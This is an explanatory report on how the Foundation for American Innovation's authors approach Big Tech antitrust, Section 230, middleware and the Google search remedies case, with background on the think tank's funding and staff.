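# The Foundation for American Innovation on Big Tech Antitrust and Concentration in AI

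## What FAI is, who writes for it, and the law in dispute

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology think tank on the American right, with offices in Washington, DC, and San Francisco. Its researchers write about artificial intelligence, telecommunications, energy and how the federal government works. Since at least 2022, some of them have also written about whether the government should use antitrust law, which protects competition, against the largest technology companies, such as Google, Apple and Meta. They also discuss what a court should order when the government wins. The same questions now come up about cloud computing and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

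The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and later became the Lincoln Network. It took its present name in April 2023, according to its *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023). FAI was small for most of its history. ProPublica's page of its tax filings, *The Foundation For American Innovation*, shows revenue of $566,305 in 2015, between $2.5 million and $4.4 million a year from 2018 to 2023, and $5.15 million in 2024. Revenue rose to around $20 million in 2025, according to preliminary and unaudited figures in *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). By then FAI had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows, who are outside affiliates. Competition policy is a modest part of its work. Its four largest programs by funding are AI, technology and telecommunications, American governance, and energy and infrastructure.

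FAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, a tax status that limits how much it may lobby. For lobbying, it works with a sister organization, FAI Action, a 501(c)(4) group with looser limits. FAI Action launched in March 2026 to advance energy and AI policy, according to an FAI quarterly letter (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). The two organizations are legally separate but share some people. Emmet Penney, who runs FAI's energy program, is also a senior advisor to FAI Action (Foundation for American Innovation, *Emmet Penney to Lead FAI's Energy & Infrastructure Program*, 2026).

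The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has what it calls an "open voice policy", whereas many think tanks expect their staff to speak with one voice. FAI staff may endorse positions, talk to the press and disagree with each other in public, so long as this fits the group's mission and values. FAI therefore "generally does not take positions as an institution". In the *Quarterly Update Q2 2025* (2025), its leadership added that a growing team means "a broader range of views at FAI".

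Strictly, then, "FAI's stance" on Google or online speech is what one or two people argued on a particular date. If several authors argue the same way for years, it is fair to speak of a tendency, but a colleague who disagrees breaks no rule. The word "generally" also allows for exceptions. In its letters to supporters, FAI sometimes credits itself as a whole with a recommendation, for example that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, should set deadlines for agencies to act on the office's advice.

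### The main authors

Luke Hogg and Joshua Levine do most of the writing on platforms and competition. Hogg came from FreedomWorks, a free-market advocacy group, where he handled federal affairs with a focus on blockchain, internet governance and regulation, according to Just Security's *Luke Hogg*. His frequent changes of title can cause confusion in citations. RealClearPolicy's *Luke Hogg* lists him as policy manager at the Lincoln Network and includes his April 2022 article on the Justice Department's support for a bill to restrain large platforms. The tax filings for 2023 and 2024 list him as director of outreach. In late 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) called him director of tech and telecom policy, and he has been a senior fellow since early 2026. His interests include national security and what Knight First Amendment Institute's *Luke Hogg* describes as a "more open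 internet ecosystem". One of his 2025 reports graded eleven American technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on their dealings in China.

Levine came to FAI from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, where he covered competition in digital markets, data privacy and AI. He was still a research fellow at FAI in late 2025 and had become director of technology and statecraft by spring 2026. The National Security Institute's profile *Joshua Levine* lists his subjects as digital competition, online expression, emerging technologies and interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's, with or without the other company's consent. He and Hogg also write together, most recently on smartphones.

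Tim Hwang is FAI's general counsel and a senior fellow, and much of his work consists of court briefs. In early 2026 he and Sam Roland, then a research fellow, filed a brief supporting the AI company Anthropic in its case against the Department of War. They argued that before the government can bar any American company from federal contracts on security grounds, it must follow the process Congress laid down. Hwang also leads Frontier Legal Defense, a newer FAI project that opposes what it regards as government overreach against AI and other emerging technologies.

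Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball write mainly about AI. The tax filings list Hammond as senior economist, and by mid-2026 he was chief economist and director of AI policy. Ball served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He was a senior fellow at FAI until July 2026, when he joined OpenAI.

### Monopolization and remedies

American antitrust law starts with the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 deals with agreements between firms, such as price fixing. Section 2 deals with monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by excluding rivals. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bring most of the large cases, but states and private companies can also sue.

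In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it acquired or kept that power willfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. Size alone is therefore not an offence. The FTC's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, failed on the first requirement. The agency accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to remove them as competitors, but in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not shown that Meta holds a monopoly today, given competition from services such as TikTok. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship by technology companies, reported that the antitrust litigator Brendan Benedict regretted that the case never reached "the part about anti-competitive effects".

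What counts as harm has long been disputed. Since the late 1970s, largely under the influence of Robert Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), courts have applied the consumer welfare standard. A judge asks whether the conduct leaves consumers worse off through higher prices, lower output, poorer quality or less innovation. Defenders say the standard gives judges something to measure and keeps them from protecting inefficient firms merely because those firms are small. Critics say it works poorly when the service is free, as search engines and social networks usually are, and leaves out harms to workers, suppliers and public debate.

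Some of those critics are now Republicans in office. In *America First Antitrust* (2026), a speech he gave as an FTC commissioner, Mark Meador argued that collusion and exclusion are objectionable "not only because of downstream price and output effects" but as abuses of power. He wants enforcers to start with a company's own documents and testimony from the market, and to weigh economic theory against that evidence. His example was Edwards Lifesciences, which tried to buy the only two companies with active clinical trials of a new heart valve treatment. Internal strategy papers named one of the two as a key "competitive threat". The example is persuasive but odd for his purpose, because a deal that gave one company both paths to a new treatment would also look bad under the ordinary consumer welfare test. The two approaches differ more clearly where prices are low or zero and the complaint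 is about coercion.

A plaintiff who proves monopolization still has to persuade the judge to order a useful remedy. A structural remedy changes what a company owns, for example by forcing it to sell its web browser. A behavioral remedy changes what the company may do, such as by forbidding exclusive contracts. Structural remedies remove the incentive to exclude rivals and need less supervision, but they are hard to undo and can destroy efficiencies. Behavioral remedies are easier to adjust, but they leave the monopolist in place with a strong incentive to get around them, so someone has to monitor compliance.

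In the Microsoft antitrust case, a trial judge ordered the company split in two in 2000. An appeals court threw the order out in 2001, and the settlement that followed restricted Microsoft's conduct instead. Among other things, Microsoft had to disclose technical interfaces so that rivals' software could work with Windows. This was an early example of an interoperability remedy, the kind FAI's writers tend to prefer.

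### What Section 230 protects

Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what users post and for moderating it, and its test does not involve competition. If a customer posts a defamatory review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the customer but generally cannot sue the site that carried the review. A second provision protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

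Congress wrote Section 230 after a New York court held in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company would have been safer leaving everything up. Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating. It does not protect companies from liability for what they write themselves, from federal criminal prosecution or from intellectual property claims. The law applies to a hobbyist's forum as much as to Facebook, so repealing or amending it to target the largest platforms would also affect small ones unless Congress made an exception for them.

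Conservatives connect this law with antitrust because many of them believe that a handful of platforms suppressed their speech, especially around the 2020 election. When Andrew Ferguson discussed the Meta case on Fox News as FTC chairman, he spoke of the platforms' power over politics and elections, and of "making sure that 2020 can never happen again". Political bias is not part of the *Grinnell* test, so a court could find that a platform treated conservatives unfairly and still find no monopolization.

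### The split on the right

Conservatives who hold the older view of antitrust are suspicious of it. They think markets correct most monopolies sooner than courts do, and that officials with broad powers over business will misuse them. The Meta ruling encouraged skeptics. In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank outside the conservative movement that shares much of this skepticism about breaking up technology companies, held a panel on the decision. Its senior counsel, Joseph Coniglio, asked whether the ruling marked "the end of antitrust populism", and pointed out that neither Google's search business nor Meta faced a break-up.

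Populists on the right have the opposite worry, that a private company can hold as much power over citizens as a government does. The Meta suit is the clearest current example of what they want. The first Trump administration filed it, the second took it to trial, and the agency wanted to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp. On the same panel, Benedict denied that the movement was over ("It's just the beginning") and listed the pending cases against Amazon and Apple. Meador is broadly in this camp, though his speech to the Bull Moose Institute, a populist group, was more about enforcing existing law vigorously than about splitting up companies. He quoted Theodore Roosevelt's line that "we draw the line against misconduct, not against wealth".

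FAI's authors are somewhere in the middle, and their careers reflect this. Hogg came from FreedomWorks. Zach Graves, FAI's president, ran the technology program at the R Street Institute and before that worked at the libertarian Cato Institute, according to the National Security Institute's *Zach Graves*. Yet in early 2026 Levine moderated a panel on AI and competition at the America First Antitrust Forum, which the Bull Moose Project organized. Sophia Bulla, an FAI research fellow, presented one version of the middle position in a 2026 paper. She argued that the European Union's digital rules contradict themselves because they require companies to keep everything useful about their products while removing every drawback, but she did not conclude that all attempts to regulate large technology firms are futile.

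### Funding and ties to industry

Meador also complained in his speech, without naming any institution, that dominant firms "populate think tanks and academia" with people who write in support of their lobbying. FAI does take money from companies whose conduct its authors write about. It publishes much about this funding, but not how much each company gives.

In 2025, philanthropic foundations and nonprofits supplied 56 percent of FAI's funding, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. On revenue of around $20 million, the industry and venture capital share comes to roughly $6 million, more than FAI's total revenue the year before. More than 150 donors contributed, with a median gift of $25,000. FAI's annual gala that November had over 45 sponsors, including "several AI frontier labs", which the group's year-end account does not name. A separate list of corporate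 supporters and event sponsors, which gives no dates or amounts, includes Anthropic and OpenAI. It also includes Meta and the three hyperscalers, or largest cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company).

The same list includes companies on the other side of the Google dispute. DuckDuckGo runs a competing search engine, and Yelp competes with Google in local search. Mozilla, also a supporter, has interests on both sides because it makes the Firefox browser and has long earned most of its income from Google's payments for search placement.

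FAI's gift policy bars donations from foreign governments and from any entity with substantial ties to a country the United States lists as a foreign adversary. It mentions TikTok, Huawei, Tencent and DJI as firms behind rising influence spending. The policy sets no limit on gifts from American companies. ProPublica's summaries of FAI's tax filings list revenue, salaries and board members, and show that contributions made up 99.1 percent of revenue in 2024, but they don't name donors. Federal law does not require a public charity to reveal its donors' names to the public.

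Other ties involve work rather than gifts. In mid-2026 the Foundation for American Innovation reported that it was one of three outside groups whose experts were helping Anthropic review how its models handle free expression and political conversations, as part of the company's election safeguards.

Dean Ball's move to OpenAI is FAI's closest link to a frontier lab. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, announced that he would start on July 6 and remain at FAI as a non-resident senior fellow. His new team works on OpenAI's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence on government, adds that the team reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer and that its work includes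 legislative proposals. Ball has been both an OpenAI employee and an FAI fellow for anything he has written about the labs since he started there.

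## Online speech: Section 230, the AICOA bill and middleware

In August 2022, FAI, then called the Lincoln Network, published a short unsigned post titled *Innovation Could Advance Free Expression Online*. Elon Musk was trying to get out of his deal to buy Twitter, which disappointed conservatives who had hoped he would loosen the site's moderation. Some Republicans in Congress had turned to an antitrust bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA). The post argued that AICOA would not fix what those Republicans were complaining about. It instead recommended middleware, which is third-party software between a platform and its users that lets each user choose how to rank or filter content. Luke Hogg had written about the bill that April, in a RealClearPolicy article on the Justice Department's letter supporting it, and he later co-edited a long report on middleware.

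### What AICOA would do

AICOA mainly targets self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. For example, an online store might list its own brand of batteries above a rival brand that sells better. In a monopolization case over such conduct, the government would first have to prove monopoly power, which the FTC failed to do against Meta. Under AICOA, it would only have to show that the company is large enough for the bill to cover and that the conduct materially harms competition.

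Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the current version of AICOA on June 10, 2026. It covers companies with average gross revenue of at least $175 billion a year and monthly users equal to at least 34 percent of the US population over age 12 (close to 100 million people). The 2022 and 2023 versions required 50 million monthly users, plus US sales or a market value above $550 billion, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). The new bill would also stop platforms from using a seller's private data to compete against that seller, locking users into default settings, or retaliating against businesses that raise legal concerns. Federal agencies and state attorneys general could sue in federal court, but private companies could not.

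More than 30 groups, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objected that the bill picks out companies by size "without requiring any demonstration that they enjoy market power". The sponsors reply in a fact sheet, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, that size only decides which companies the bill covers and that liability depends on what they do. This answers only part of the objection, because the same conduct does much less damage when a company lacks market power. A large store with strong competitors, for example, would lose customers if it hid better products. A judge would have to consider this when deciding whether the harm to competition was material.

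No earlier version became law. The House Judiciary Committee approved one by 24 votes to 20 in 2021. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved another in 2022 over the opposition of six Republicans, but did not take up the 2023 bill. The 2026 bill has support from both parties, including the populist Republican Josh Hawley and the committee's senior Democrat, Dick Durbin. It went to the same Senate committee, which Grassley chairs, and appears to have stayed there. FAI is not on the sponsors' list of endorsers, though three of its corporate supporters, Mozilla, Yelp and DuckDuckGo, are.

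### Whether the bill reaches moderation

The 2022 post based its case against AICOA on a press conference. Ken Buck, the senior Republican on the House antitrust subcommittee, said that conservatives should support the bill because of "the threat to free speech that Big Tech poses". Minutes later, Klobuchar said that the bill "is about competition; it's not focused on content". The post concluded that the bill was irrelevant to what most conservatives cared about.

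The exchange showed that the bill's supporters wanted different things from it, but the text was less clear than Klobuchar suggested. One clause barred platforms from enforcing their terms of service against businesses in a discriminatory way that harmed competition, and platforms moderate content by enforcing their terms of service. In June 2022 four Democratic senators, including Schatz and Wyden, asked Klobuchar to add a sentence saying that the clause created no liability for moderation. David Cicilline, the House sponsor, replied that the bill would not change the law on moderation (Cicilline (2022)). Senator Ted Cruz, who voted for the bill in committee, liked it because it could create the liability these Democrats feared. Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to the bill, quoted him as saying that it would "unleash the trial lawyers".

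Both sides were partly right, because AICOA had some bearing on moderation, but only in unusual cases. It would have done little for a person Facebook suspended over a political post, since that person is not a business competing on the platform. It might have done more for a rival service. Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from their app stores in January 2021, and under AICOA the government could have argued that this was discriminatory enforcement that harmed competition.

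The same argument resumed in 2026. Grassley listed "censorship" among the abuses the new bill addresses, and Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said that the largest companies had been "silencing conservatives". Yet the sponsors state in their fact sheet that the bill gives enforcers no power to dictate "content outcomes". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, disagreed and warned that the bill would give the Trump administration new enforcement powers that it could use in moderation disputes, according to MLex's *US Big Tech bill turns content moderation disputes into antitrust enforcement* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a civil liberties group, endorsed the bill and praised most of the revisions.

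The 2022 post also discussed two more direct approaches. Some conservatives wanted to amend or repeal Section 230's liability shield. The post noted the opposing view that this could make the problem worse. A company that can be sued over what its users write has good reason to delete anything risky, including legal political speech.

Texas had tried the second approach, treating large platforms as common carriers, like telephone companies, and forbidding them to remove posts for the viewpoint expressed. Daphne Keller of Stanford, quoted in the paper, objected that such laws give users no new choices and "just tell platforms to impose the state's preferred speech rules". This approach has looked weaker since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court did not finally settle the challenge to the Texas law, but a majority indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial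 choices in a feed such as Facebook's.

### How middleware works

The idea became widely known through a 2020 paper by a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In April 2024 FAI and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a symposium on how to put it into practice. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024), the resulting report, presents the views of its contributors, who include Fukuyama and Keller, not those of FAI or Stanford. Hogg's co-editor, Renée DiResta, studies online influence at Georgetown University.

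Today a social media company usually stores posts, decides what to remove or label, and ranks the rest for each user. Middleware leaves storage with the company but lets outsiders moderate and rank posts too. A newspaper, church, fact-checking group or specialist company could supply a feed or a filter, and users could combine several. The platform would keep its own rules and ranking as one option, and would probably still remove illegal material for everyone.

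Suppose a user in Ohio wants local news and no national politics. On Bluesky, a social network built to allow this, her local newspaper could offer a feed. The newspaper writes a program that selects posts from a public index that another service maintains. She subscribes in the app. Whenever she opens the feed, the app gets a list of posts from the newspaper's program, fetches them and displays them in that order. She can also subscribe to a labeling service that tags violent images, and choose whether the app hides those images, puts a warning on them or ignores the tag. If the newspaper starts adding national politics, she can switch to another feed and keep her account, contacts and old posts.

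Somebody has to pay for the newspaper's program and the labelers' time. Hogg and colleagues consider subscriptions, a share of the platform's advertising revenue, small payments per use, donations and grants. Block Party, a tool that let Twitter users block harassers in bulk, offered a free version and charged for extra features. It had paying customers but shut down after losing access to Twitter's data.

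### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

A middleware company can try to connect to a platform without its cooperation by logging in with the user's permission and reading or changing what the user sees. This is risky because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization and lets the computer's owner sue for damages.

The 2022 post cited a case in which Facebook used the law to stop a startup from letting its users post on Facebook. The startup, Power Ventures, ran Power.com, which brought together a person's accounts on several social networks. Facebook sent Power a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its computers, but Power got around the block. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly refused permission. Facebook recovered very little money, but nearly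 a decade of litigation put Power out of business. A startup that knew this history would worry more about the cost of being sued than about losing.

Hogg and colleagues therefore want Congress to allow civil claims only when the access does significant harm to the platform, and want courts to dismiss weak claims quickly. They would also like clearer consent rules in the wiretapping laws and exemptions from a copyright law against breaking digital locks. They welcome a 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed one part of the anti-hacking law, but consider it insufficient.

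Section 230 might also help, because it protects companies that supply tools for screening out unwanted material as well as platforms. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, asked a court to rule that it protected a tool he planned to build to let people unfollow everyone on Facebook at once. The judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because the tool did not exist yet, but said he could file again once he had built it. Hogg and colleagues suggest that Congress settle the question by writing the protection into the law.

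### Objections

Cost is a serious obstacle to completely replacing a large platform's ranking. Users publish perhaps 500 million posts a day on X, and a ranking service has to choose among them in a fraction of a second. No small company could copy and index that much material alone. The report suggests that a few well-funded services could do the indexing for many small feed providers, as happens on Bluesky. A cheaper alternative is to intercept each batch of posts on its way to the user's app and reorder, add or remove items. This doesn't fully replace the platform's ranking, but academic researchers already do it in experiments without asking the platforms.

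Privacy is a harder problem because a user's feed contains other people's posts. If she lets a middleware company read her Facebook feed, the company also receives posts that her friends shared privately and never agreed to pass on. One solution is to run the company's program on the platform's own servers, so that the company never sees the data, but this would make middleware more dependent on the platforms it is supposed to weaken. Hogg and colleagues admit that it would also turn the platform into something like a cloud provider, and that few platforms would pay for it unless they earned money from it or the law required it.

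Most people never change their default settings, and the report concedes that middleware will remain a niche product until it is worth the trouble. Its contributors expect demand to begin with people who have a pressing need, such as targets of harassment, and to spread as familiar brands offer feeds that need no technical knowledge. If demand grows, they worry that middleware companies could compete by being addictive and repeat the platforms' faults.

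Critics most often say that middleware would worsen echo chambers. People could choose feeds that confirm what they already believe, and only those who had subscribed to a labeler would see its label on a false story. Hogg and colleagues propose measuring whether a feed promotes posts that appeal across political divides, then using the scores to set defaults, warn users or certify feeds. They acknowledge that somebody would have to decide what counts as a good score. A certifying body with that power could become the kind of central authority over speech that middleware was meant to avoid, even if it were an industry group or a panel of ordinary users, as they suggest. Middleware also does little for a victim of harassment if it hides abusive posts from her while everyone else can still read them.

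The last difficulty is that platforms can withdraw access whenever they like. The 2022 post expressed hope that Musk's promise to publish Twitter's algorithm would lead to a "blossoming" of outside tools, but under Musk the company put access to its data behind a paywall, and Block Party's tool was one casualty. Hogg and colleagues offer platforms inducements such as protection from lawsuits over what outside companies do. Facebook had reason to want this, having paid a $5 billion fine after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused its users' data. Hogg and colleagues also discuss forcing platforms to give access, through antitrust remedies, new powers for existing agencies or the ACCESS Act, a dormant bill that would make large platforms let users hand control of their settings to an outside service. Platforms could challenge such a law under the First Amendment, though it would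 interfere with their editorial choices less than the Texas law does. The report goes further toward regulation than the 2022 post, which favored leaving antitrust law alone. Its contributors even consider a new agency, although they think it may be the least feasible option.

### How it has fared

Bluesky is the best test so far. Jack Dorsey funded it while he ran Twitter, to give Twitter an open system of this kind, and it later became an independent company. It had reached 20 million users by December 2024, helped by people leaving X. Users had built popular feeds, including one for artists and one for posts by Black users, and Meta announced that its competing app, Threads, would add custom feeds. Moderation went less well, as volunteer labelers struggled with the volume of requests and some teams broke up over disagreements.

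Bluesky therefore shows that middleware works on a network designed for it. It is weaker evidence that middleware would work on Facebook or YouTube, whose owners have no comparable reason to open their platforms to it. In early 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute held a conference called "Can Middleware Save Social Media?" The Foundation for American Innovation reported that Hogg and Richard Reisman, a non-resident senior fellow who contributed to the 2024 report, spoke there.

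### From social media to AI

Complaints about political bias now extend to AI models. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the six Republicans who had voted against AICOA in committee, released a nearly 300-page draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the bill would end Section 230, require outside audits of AI systems for discrimination based on political affiliation, and let federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Ending Section 230 would also remove the protection for filtering tools that Zuckerman relied on.

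Blaine Dillingham, an FAI research fellow, and Samuel Hammond attack the draft in FAI's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), mostly over testing, copyright and liability. They mention the "revocation of Section 230" once, in the closing paragraph, as one of several reasons to reject the bill, and they do not discuss the political audits. The draft would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request before they could release a model. Dillingham and Hammond object that hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and that weights are among the most valuable things a spy could steal. They prefer voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already works with the companies.

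On copyright, they object that the draft would rule out fair use as a defense for training on protected works and would treat any output that "derives from" such a work as infringement. They argue that this would make almost every major model illegal, since every output derives from training data in some sense. They support some of the draft, including a rule that foreign developers name an agent in the United States whom Americans can serve with a lawsuit.

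The critique comes closest to the speech debate when it cites the White House's AI framework, which asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan reasons. It tells the bill's supporters to heed the framework, but as part of an argument about model weights. The same principle would count against compulsory audits for political bias if officials used them to push companies toward particular answers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more directly that the bill would "restrict speech".

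FAI's experts took part in a review of Anthropic's models, a voluntary counterpart to the audits in Blackburn's draft. A company could not drop those audits or ignore their results, as it can with a voluntary review. FAI's announcement gives no findings or criteria, and Anthropic is one of FAI's corporate supporters, so it is hard to judge how demanding the review was.

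## Google Search and smartphones: which remedies FAI authors support

In 2020 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over contracts that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, DC, ruled that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act by illegally protecting its monopoly in search. In April 2025, during the trial over remedies, Joshua Levine argued in an article that Mehta should order Google to open its search index to competitors but should not make it sell its Chrome browser.

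### The ruling and the payments

A browser's default search engine handles whatever a user types into the address bar, unless the user picks another one. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 for contracts that made it the default, according to *Searching for a Solution* (Levine 2025). Apple receives by far the most, about $20 billion. Samsung received between $1 billion and $1.5 billion for pre-loading Chrome and Google's app store, and Google's payments cover 80 percent of Mozilla's operating budget.

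Mehta objected to these contracts because they were exclusive. Few people change a default, so the contracts denied rivals a large share of searches, along with the data and advertising revenue a search engine needs to improve. He found that Google had monopolies in two markets, general search and the text ads shown with search results.

Levine accepts that Google first won on quality, helped by $292.1 billion in capital spending since 2005, but thinks it then used the contracts to protect its lead. Google denies that it used them this way. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), its vice president for regulatory affairs, wrote that people use Google "because they want to" and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they feature it for its quality.

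### Levine's three options

Levine called Google's own proposed remedy the "rubber mallet." It would loosen Google's contracts for three years. He thought this would stop the illegal conduct but leave Google as dominant as before. He called the Justice Department's package the "sledgehammer." It would require Google to sell Chrome and possibly Android, share its search index, stop buying search companies and accept monitoring of its AI plans.

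He preferred a "claw hammer", which would curb payments for default status and make Google share its index and data without breaking up the company. He is not exact about how far to curb the payments, writing of "reform" in one place and "preventing" them in another. He also doubts that ending them would do much by itself. Apple might keep Google as the default without being paid because its customers like it, and Mozilla could lose the income that pays for Gecko, its browser engine (the software that turns a web page's code into what the user sees).

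Levine opposes selling Chrome mainly because of how a sale could affect markets other than search. Google pays to develop Blink, Chrome's engine, which other companies can use in their browsers. By some measures, Blink is faster and more secure than Apple's engine. Google also gives away Android, which small companies have used to build new operating systems. Levine concedes that Google does both because more web use brings in more advertising money. But a buyer without a search business might have less reason to keep paying for Blink, and Apple would then face weaker competition.

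Judges have also been reluctant to order break-ups. By September 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC had failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### How index syndication would work

A search index is a huge, organized record of what is on the web. Building one is so expensive that many smaller search engines license results from Google or Microsoft. Index syndication would require Google to give rivals access to its index and results so they could build competing products.

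Suppose a small search engine promises not to track its users. When someone searches for a rare disease, it sends the query to Google through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Google returns the matching pages. The small engine can then reorder them, add its own material and sell its own ads, without first indexing the whole web.

Levine expects Google to delay complying, as Microsoft did when it had to disclose its interfaces, so he wants the court to write fines into the order, as the Justice Department did in its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster. A technical committee of outside experts would supervise the work. Within the first six months, it would run a pilot on part of the index to find out what syndication costs and how well it performs.

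Privacy is hard to protect because people type very personal things into search engines. Levine suggests software that filters out sensitive details, or differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that general patterns survive but individuals are hard to pick out. He admits this would take a lot of computing power and engineering. It also works least well for rare queries, where small engines are weakest, because a search that only three people have made is hard to disguise. For security, he would limit access to approved companies and exclude any with ties to foreign adversaries.

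### The Bing experiment

Levine also discusses choice screens, which ask users to pick a search engine when they set up a device or browser. The European Union's version did little for competition. To explain why, Levine cites *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025, revised 2026), a study in which Allcott, Castillo and three other economists paid people to use Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

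They recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024, of whom 1,461 stayed in the final sample. A browser extension recorded which search engine each person used for the next two months. At the start, 96 percent used Google. The economists then assigned the Google users at random to several groups:

- Some simply had to choose a default, as on a choice screen. Only 1.2 percent switched to Bing.
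- Others could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, with no instructions afterwards. Of these, 81 percent accepted. Among those who complied, Bing still had 46 percent of searches two months later.
- The largest group could earn a payment, usually $10, by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose again. At $10, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those who switched chose to stay.

Levine writes that more than half of the people who switched were still using Bing after two months, but neither version of the paper supports a figure that high. The 46 percent figure also overstates how much people liked Bing. When the economists asked those who had stayed with Bing after the two-day offer why they had done so, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing. The 33 percent figure is better evidence of preference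 because those people had to choose.

Even so, Levine is right about the main point, that people judge a search engine better once they have used it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points, because most people would pick the name they know. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 points but leave users worse off by about $73 each per year, since many strongly prefer Google and would not get around to switching back. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then showing a choice screen would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users almost no worse off. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones.

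The same study casts doubt on Levine's main remedy. Using Bing's records, the economists estimated that access to all of Google's query and click data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a common measure of relevance, from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, which had no statistically clear effect on how many kept using it. They conclude that sharing this data would hardly change market shares, though they call this part of the study more speculative.

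Syndication could still help a company with no index much more than extra data would help Bing, which already has one. But that company would also have to get people to try its product, which better results alone would not do. Levine calls syndication "perhaps" the most effective remedy, but the experiment suggests that a delayed choice screen would do more.

### What the court ordered

Mehta announced his remedy in September 2025 and settled the details in a final judgment that December. The remedy is close to what Levine had proposed, except on the payments and the choice screen.

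| Issue | Levine, April 2025 | The court |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive default contracts | End them | Bans them |
| Payments for default status | Curb or prevent them | Allows them, but limits default contracts to one year |
| Index and data | Access through an API, starting with a pilot | Google must share some index and user data with qualified competitors and syndicate results to them |
| Chrome | No sale | No sale |
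| Choice screen | A better version, with advice from the technical committee | Not required |
| Generative AI | No separate rule | Contract limits also cover Google's Gemini app |
| Duration | Longer than Google's three years | Six years |

Mehta allowed the payments to continue largely because a ban could badly hurt the companies that receive them, as Levine had feared for Mozilla. The court went further than Levine on generative AI. Levine had written that AI models with web search were not near-term replacements for a search engine, and he had included monitoring Google's AI plans in the package of remedies he rejected. Mehta saw AI chatbots as the most promising challengers to Google, so he extended the contract limits to Gemini to prevent Google from using the same kind of deal to shut them out.

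The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but data sharing has been slow. As of late May, Google had not yet been required to hand over any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The five-member technical committee had not settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for which companies qualify. By October, Google was complaining to the district court that the government wanted measures beyond what Mehta had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Levine's six-month pilot would have helped by producing figures on cost and performance before the parties had to argue about permanent terms.

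### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 and wants the judges to throw out the whole case, including the finding that it broke the law. Its central argument is that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

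The government's appeal is narrower. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, defends the data sharing, the syndication and the rules on AI products, and asks the court to reconsider only Mehta's refusal to ban default payments. It does not try to revive the sale of Chrome. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

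Levine's co-operative technical committee and syndication plan would survive only if Google loses on both liability and remedy on appeal. The appeals court could also uphold the liability finding but send the remedy back to Mehta.

### Objections from both sides

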